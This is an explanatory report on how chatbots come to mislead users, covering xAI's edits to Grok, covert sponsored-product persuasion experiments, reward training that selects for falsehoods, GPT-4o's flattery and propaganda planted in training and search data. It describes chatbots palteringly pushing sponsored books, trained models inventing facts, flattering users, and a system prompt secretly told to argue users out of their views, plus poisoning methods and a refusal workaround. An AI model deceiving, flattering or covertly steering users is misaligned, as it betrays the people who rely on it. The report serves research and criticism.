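Owners, advertisers and training can all make a chatbot mislead its users, but the kind of evidence differs. Owners have steered chatbots while the public was using them. Companies have started to put sponsored content into chatbots, but the evidence that a chatbot can quietly steer shoppers comes from experiments. The evidence for most falsehoods that arise from training also comes from experiments, although users of a leading product have also encountered flattery that training produced.

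### Grok and "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. That day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and HBO with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa (Newsday, 2025). Musk has repeatedly promoted this conspiracy theory, which alleges a plot to exterminate white people, particularly farmers. According to *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025), police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the usual motive is theft.

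When a user asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok answered, then added that some people consider "white genocide" in South Africa real, that courts and experts attribute the farm attacks there to general crime, and that it was sceptical of both accounts. Little of this is false when each sentence is read alone, but the reply misleads by presenting a debunked claim as an open dispute, which is closer to paltering than to lying.

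Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got the same material. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had written the response into Grok and by mistake made it appear far more often than intended. If she is right, a more careful edit would have reached only people who asked about South Africa, few of whom would have had reason to suspect anything.

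Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies had largely stopped by Thursday and that many had been deleted. Late that day, nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

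The statement confirms how the claims got into Grok's replies, but not who wanted them there or why. Grok's reply to Fortune was that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real. That is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible but false account of its instructions, and Grok's earlier replies had not accepted the claim.

### Other changes to Grok

In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to answer questions about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. Nolan (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for that change too.

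The company itself made other changes. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025). In July xAI added an instruction for Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. In one answer from that time, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" (Fortune, 2025). The same week, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the prompt (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison also found that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, which Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025)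 treated as proof of propaganda.

The New York Times tested the cumulative effect of xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt by asking it 41 political questions under successive versions (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly those on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). So xAI could shift Grok's politics with a few sentences, but not precisely. Most of these answers are opinions, so the test shows that xAI could steer Grok, not that it made Grok lie.

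A chatbot can lean politically without an instruction from its owner. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test by Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and demanded a single name. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

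Parikh then repeated 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined the other five. Grok declined 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. GPT's lean seems to come from its training, whereas Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of text that the researchers had not written and could not read. That text might have directed the searches or been harmless.

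The test used the companies' developer interfaces. The consumer apps refused to name a candidate until Parikh found prompts that got around the refusal. OpenAI objects that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The lean would matter more on questions the apps do answer, such as which issues are most important in a race.

### Omissions that a state requires

A government can also decide what a chatbot leaves out. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, it responded to questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square by suggesting a change of subject.

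A user can see a refusal like that and look elsewhere. A fluent history of modern China that skips the killings is more misleading, because a reader who doesn't already know about them won't notice the gap. Some of DeepSeek's filtering happens in its own app and some comes from the model's training, so an American company that runs a downloaded copy may keep some of the omissions without wanting them. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this comes from deliberate training and how much from Chinese text that was already censored.

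### Chatbots that steer shoppers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant searched a catalogue of 5,495 books and chose one to receive. At each search, the system randomly selected a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited the reader no better, on average, than the rest.

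Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one chatbot group, the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally. In the other chatbot groups, it had instructions to persuade people to choose them.

| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
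|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give 20%. The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people with the persuading chatbot and 14.6% of those with the secretive one reported any bias, though those who did could usually name the right book. The five models did about equally well.

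The chatbots rarely made things up, and fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of others. Instead, the chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book, praised it warmly, and gave its rivals caveats or a flat summary. Giving a true warning about one book while leaving out the faults of another is paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Playing down the alternatives was the tactic most closely linked to customers choosing a sponsored book. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so the link may partly reflect which customers prompted them.

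The labels may have helped more than the result suggests. The measured drop was 5.7 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The researchers also collected the labelled group's data about three weeks after the unlabelled group's.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created real interest, since people kept the books it pushed as often as those they had found themselves. However, most participants preferred the dollar, so they cannot have cared much which book they got. Steering someone's choice of a mortgage or a medicine might be harder. But a real advertiser would promote products that suit the customer, which should be easier than promoting random ones.

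### How a reward can select for falsehoods

An instruction to favour a product at least leaves a written trace. Training can produce false claims without one, in the following way:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. Somebody or something picks the best. It could be a paid rater, a customer, a voter or a count of clicks.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the winner.
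4. The process repeats with the changed model.

Whoever picks the winner sees the answers but often not the facts. Suppose a model writes sales pitches for the herbal capsule, and 2% of them contain an invented benefit. Customers compare two pitches at a time, and an invented benefit beats an honest pitch 60% of the time. If p is the share of pitches with an invention and w is the chance that such a pitch beats an honest one, the share among the winners is

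p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

With p = 0.02 and w = 0.6, this comes to 2.4%. If the model learns to reproduce the winners' share exactly, the share rises to about 11% after ten rounds, although nobody asked the model to invent anything or knew that it had.

With w at 50% the share stays at 2%, and below 50% it falls. Training therefore selects for falsehoods only when the judge prefers them to the truth. Falsehoods had no clear advantage in the political experiments where Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model, but they are more likely to have one when the judge is a customer who wants good news and can't test the product.

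### Models trained to win sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran one round of such training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, who compared two messages at a time and explained their choices. One version of the training taught the models to imitate the winning message. The other also taught them to predict the audience's comments, and usually worked better.

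Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages against the source material. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before and after the second kind of training.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
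| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Some trained models made up details despite instructions to stay truthful. One described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's summary reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8%, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The summary also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the version of Qwen with that rise gained only 2.4 points in votes.

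El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the improvement carried over from simulated customers to real people. But training had added misrepresentations to only about 3 in every 1,000 pitches, far too few to explain a 6-point advantage over an even split. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier or more specific writing, with the extra falsehoods as a by-product.

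When the researchers repeated the training with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of by life stories, exaggerated marketing and populism rose again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The results on marketing and populism are the most reliable.

No one has shown that a company has released a chatbot trained this way on sales or votes. OpenAI's service rejected the job when El and Zou tried to use it to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task. They know of no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

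### Flattery

Many chatbot users like to be agreed with. Sharma and others, cited in *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), traced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to training on human feedback. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, so the model learned to agree. In Liang and colleagues' shopping simulations, a similar reward led to false claims about products.

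Flattery is the clearest case of a training fault to reach the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Its pre-release tests had missed the problem. When a model praises a bad business plan because its training rewarded approval, the false praise fits the functional definition of a strategic lie, even though OpenAI did not intend to deceive anyone.

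### Persuasion that nobody requested

Besides flattering users by agreeing with them, a chatbot may push an opinion of its own. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They turned 40 Reddit posts on politics, marketing, mental health and general explanations into questions, and had a language model play the user in 15 styles. The chatbots had no instruction to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts.

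The figure is less alarming than it looks, because the techniques counted include plain logical argument. This was the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. Chatbots also tend to write long answers, which leave more room for a technique to appear. Framing, or choosing which side of a matter to emphasise, could mislead, and it appeared in 34.3% of the chatbots' replies. But the audit did not check whether the replies were true or whether they changed anyone's mind. It tested models that companies have released, though no real users took part.

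Chang and colleagues tested whether training could make a model try to persuade people without being told to. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, talk with simulated users who doubted a claim. They then trained it on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing all deliberately deceptive ones. Before this training, the model tried to talk users into conspiracy claims 23% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 59% of the time. For claims that nearly everyone would consider harmful, the rate rose from 0% to 4%. In one example, the model told a user who condemned kidnapping and torture that such measures might sometimes be necessary.

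Adjusting the model's internal activity without retraining it, whether towards persuasion or towards traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic", did not reliably have this effect.

A company that trains a sales assistant on honest arguments could therefore end up with one that also argues for falsehoods. But the model may simply have learned to defend whatever claim it was given, because each training example was a claim followed by an argument for it. The experiment also counted attempts to persuade without measuring whether they changed anyone's mind, and it trained only one model, whose 7 billion parameters make it far smaller than those behind leading chatbots.

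## Can outsiders plant falsehoods in what chatbots say?

Outsiders can get falsehoods into chatbots' answers by planting sources that end up in training data or web search results. This works mainly on subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. Chatbots usually reject such falsehoods on well-covered subjects. Most of the research concerns Russian propaganda, but American political candidates are now also trying to change what chatbots tell voters.

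### Two ways in

Web search is the faster way to plant a falsehood. Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' answers about elections, found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). A chatbot's owner can also react quickly by blocking an unreliable site from its searches.

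Planting text in training data takes longer, because the text has to be online when developers collect data for a new model. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose monthly releases each contain about 2 billion items. Blocking a website does not remove what a model has already learned from it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, says the only fix is a full and very expensive retraining, although post-training or a web search might keep the model from repeating the falsehood.

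Chatbots are most vulnerable to planted falsehoods in data voids, which are topics with little reliable material. Thousands of news reports and reference works cover who started the war in Ukraine, so a few hundred propaganda pages make little difference to a chatbot's answer. But if someone asks about a secret weapons laboratory that a propagandist invented in a small town, the only pages that mention it may be the propagandist's, because journalists rarely report that something does not exist.

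### From a fake video to a chatbot's answer

One false claim that reached a chatbot began with a video made to look like it came from the French magazine Le Point. The video claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed illegally. Le Point had never reported this. A network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video.

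NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how testers asked Meta AI in July 2026 whether the story was true. The chatbot attributed the claim to a report by Le Point and set out "what's been reported". It added only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation of the numbers.

That caution left out the main problem, that the report was a forgery. A reader who trusts Le Point would have had good reason to believe the answer. The video could also mislead people directly, so whoever made it may not have had chatbots in mind.

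### The Pravda network

The Pravda network (Russian for "truth") is the best-known case of suspected source planting. VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign information operations, described it in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat. It has about 150 websites, about 40 of which are in Russian and named after regions of Ukraine. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites carry no original content and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

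The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that this material was probably flooding the training data of large language models (LLMs). It argued that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gave the full breakdown as 33.5% repeated, 48.2% debunked and 18.2% inconclusive. The same month, DFRLab's *Russia-linked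 Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users add to posts. A claim on Wikipedia looks more reliable to a reader, and possibly to a chatbot, than the same claim on a propaganda site.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. 34 answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood. Most of the others included a warning or tied the claims to known disinformation, though about a third presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports".

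Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 20 came from five questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and 14 came from five questions taken from NewsGuard. None came from the three questions about claims that major media had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because they find no better sources, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

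The evidence for data voids is good, but it does not rule out deliberate planting. The researchers argue that successful grooming would affect answers on all kinds of topics, but a planter would expect to succeed mainly where nobody contradicts the claim. They also argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes everything. This suggests that the network isn't choosing its targets carefully, but a site that republishes millions of articles will fill some voids anyway, and users would get the same false answer in either case.

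Links also show only what a chatbot found in a search. Of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, at least 17 had no Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The falsehoods in answers without Pravda links may have come from other websites or from training data, but the test cannot show which.

Later evidence suggests that the Pravda network matters less than early reports implied. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth cited a source tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. ChatGPT listed an article from the Russian state outlet RT alongside verified sources on war crimes. It cited a copy reposted by an Azerbaijani website, which blocking RT's own site would not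 have caught.

### Leading questions and neutral ones

The wording of a question strongly affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, a neutral question was whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers. A biased version assumed it was and asked when Ukraine would surrender. In a "malicious" version, the user posed as a journalist and requested examples of Ukraine dragging men off the street to conscript them. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources more than twice as often in response to malicious questions as to neutral ones.

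NewsGuard also mixes types of question. An early audit, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), used neutral questions, leading questions and requests from a user with bad intentions. The chatbots repeated stories from fake local news sites in about a third of their answers. An average across all three types does not show how often an ordinary, curious user would be misled.

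Tests also differ in what they count as a failure. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods more than half the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't spread the claim. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and counted citations of state-controlled media such as RT and China's Global Times. But a chatbot might cite these outlets only to describe a government's position.

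| Test | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Repeating a false claim from the Pravda network | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Supporting a false Kremlin-linked claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Citing a source tied to the Russian state | 11% (neutral), 18% (biased), 24% (malicious) |
| Forum AI, May 2026, foreign policy questions | Citing any state-controlled source | 35% |
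| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | Failing to debunk a pro-China falsehood | 24% (Western chatbots), 53% (Chinese) |

The gap between the first two rows is hard to explain. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and of counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's breakdown does list debunked claims separately, but NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders cannot check these criticisms. The choice of questions cannot explain the whole gap, because five of the 13 questions in the academic test came from NewsGuard. The academic test also covered four chatbots instead of ten, and some companies may have blocked the Pravda sites after NewsGuard's report.

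Nobody outside the companies has good data on how people word such questions. Someone who has already seen a rumour may well ask a leading question about it, so the higher rates may be realistic for people a campaign has already reached.

### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

A false answer from a chatbot is more worrying if the user would otherwise have found the truth. The NPR test in which Meta AI repeated the Le Point story helps assess this because it compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the testers wrote a neutral question and a leading one. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

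The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it rejected the claim at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the question had a false premise.

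When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often. Their advantage may be larger in ordinary use, because a search engine could pass with one accurate link that a user might never click.

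The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. They debunked the falsehoods more than half the time, but they failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries mostly debunked the claims, Microsoft Bing's mostly did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half. Many more people see these summaries than seek out a chatbot for news.

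Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar objection. The questions were all in English, and 15 stories is a small sample. NewsGuard's researchers had already investigated every story, so the test provides little evidence of how chatbots handle claims that no fact-checker has noticed.

Chatbots probably do worst on those claims. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found in a working paper that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This fits Wack's finding, though the sources may have reflected thin coverage of the topic rather than caused the failure.

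### Propaganda in training data

DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive for propaganda to find out whether it reaches models through training. The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, they would make up only about one in 50,000 items. But most of the other items aren't about Ukraine or NATO, so the network's share of the text on those subjects would be much larger.

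The researchers could not test whether a model had learned from the Pravda articles, because the large open model they used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text collected up to December 2023, before the network published most of its material. They instead tested a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. When given the article's opening, the model reproduced much of the rest almost word for word.

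This shows that the article was very probably in the training data, but not that a chatbot would endorse the story. The researchers gave the beginning of the article to a base model, which has had no post-training and continues whatever text it receives. A model can memorise a false text and still have learned from other sources that it is false.

Many attempts to plant falsehoods may fail by accident. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. It also held pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names, but the ones the researchers checked contained no article text because of how the firms had built their sites.

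DFRLab cites an October 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents taught the models to produce gibberish after an unusual trigger phrase, and nothing else in the training data conflicted with that. Planted documents meant to change a model's answers about the war in Ukraine, however, would have to compete with a vast amount of other text.

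Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that propaganda can change a model's answers in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched a public training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere before anyone collected it.

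The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an older open model with little Chinese in its training data, on different sets of Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 news articles scripted by the state, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Other Chinese documents also made its answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and referred to the "people's democracy".

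The experiment probably exaggerates what the same number of articles would do among the billions of documents in a commercial model's training data. But commercial models showed a matching pattern, giving more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, models also gave more favourable answers about governments that had more control over the media. Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been unintentional. China's government writes for its own public, and AI companies collect that text, so a state can influence even models it does not regulate.

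Developers can remove some propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports filtering out the Pravda network's sites and screening Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. Blocking sites works less well against text that has been copied elsewhere, as most of the Chinese material had been.

### Candidates and partisan outlets

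Domestic campaigns can exploit the same weaknesses in chatbots as foreign propagandists, often without saying anything false. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that a chatbot recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses. He published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, including some about his own work for small businesses. When asked again, the chatbot favoured him. Chatbots' answers vary, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that the website changed the chatbot's answer. Still, it is troubling that a chatbot that appears neutral to voters may have been relying on a candidate's description of himself.

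Lloyd had help from CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something that shows candidates what chatbots tell voters about them. Sometimes chatbots have no information about a race. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area whose race chatbots did not recognise. He arranged profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the contest. Filling a data void this way helps voters, but a less scrupulous candidate could have provided only his own side.

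Larger campaigns can go further. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report, describes a proposal from the Texas firm Visigent to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The firm offered to create hundreds of policy pages, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and revise the material until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. Like training on customers' choices, this trial and error could select for strategic lies if a misleading comparison with an opponent worked better than a fair one. Firms in this business charge from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for services that include consulting and media. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the document does not show that the campaign accepted the offer.

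Partisan material already reaches voters through chatbots. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, written by political consultants, describes AI answers in one state that cited a candidate's campaign advertisement as a factual source on the opponent's economic policy. In *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries*, Gehrke found that right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and the Free Beacon appeared regularly in AI answers about controversies involving the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. They appeared about a third as often in answers about those involving her rival James Talarico, although his negative coverage did not seem much lighter. Gehrke suggests that right-wing sites had worked less hard, or less successfully, at getting stories about Talarico into AI answers.

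Conservatives make the opposite complaint. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative group, told Fox News that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media. Forum AI's test gives both sides some support, since the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok's mostly leaned right. But these leans could come from training as well as from the sources. Citing a partisan outlet is misleading mainly when the chatbot presents the outlet's claims as neutral fact.

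Reliable publishers may also be making their work harder for chatbots to use. The consultancy Dewey Square Group reported in February 2026 that far-right websites and sites with very low factual standards were more open to AI tools than centre-left or highly factual ones. Waight and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, with producers of high-quality text increasingly restricting access while governments give their text away. A newspaper that blocks AI companies to protect its income may therefore leave a data void that others can fill.

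## Does persuasion in experiments carry over to ordinary life and elections?

The evidence so far suggests that persuasion in experiments carries over only partly to ordinary life and elections. Chatbots can change the minds of people who sit through a long argument with them, but few people do that unless someone pays them. In the best field experiment, a chatbot that slipped arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of a single open debate. There was no clear sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections, although a small effect would have been almost impossible to detect.

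### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. People first receive a message, and then they accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on them. If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points but only 1 voter in 100 has one, average opinion moves by 0.1 points.

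Chen and colleagues used this framework to estimate the cost of persuading a voter. In their first experiment, where an older Claude model only matched a human advocate's video, roughly 5 percentage points of both the chatbot's and the video's effect remained five weeks later. To find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey, the researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, and later ran others that offered them a dollar to do it. They also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

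| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisements and $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The first row assumes that a real advertisement keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey, where people are told to watch closely. At 0.05 percentage points per viewing, persuading one person takes 2,000 viewings and costs $100. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives nearly the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, from the version of the study published in 2026.

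The chatbot's advantage depends on assuming that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its survey effect in real life while the chatbot keeps all of its own. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive in real life. The lowest answer was 1%, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would move opinions by 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Advertising becomes the cheapest method once it keeps slightly more than 2% of its survey effect. The chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey too, since in the transcripts, people who came through Meta were less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

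Getting enough people to talk to a chatbot is also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, only 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of all American adults saw the offer and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and 57,000 would change their minds. Chen and colleagues later found that newer models are more persuasive than advertisements, but greater persuasiveness does not make more people start a conversation.

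### A chatbot with a hidden aim

An AI company whose chatbot already has millions of users does not have to buy attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether such a company could quietly change its users' opinions.

The researchers built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and offered web search, voice and file uploads. They emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could import their preferences from their usual chatbot. After participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

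For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that had been secretly instructed, in its system prompt, to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. The other two groups used the ordinary version. At the end, one of them, with 632 people, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI. The others chatted about autumn. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

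| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinions (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The stealth effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Its plausible range is about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations, and the range for the 1-point change in support is −1.6 to 3.7 points. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear effect and no sign of one building up.

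### Why the stealth effect was small

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention of UBI. The chatbot brought it up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

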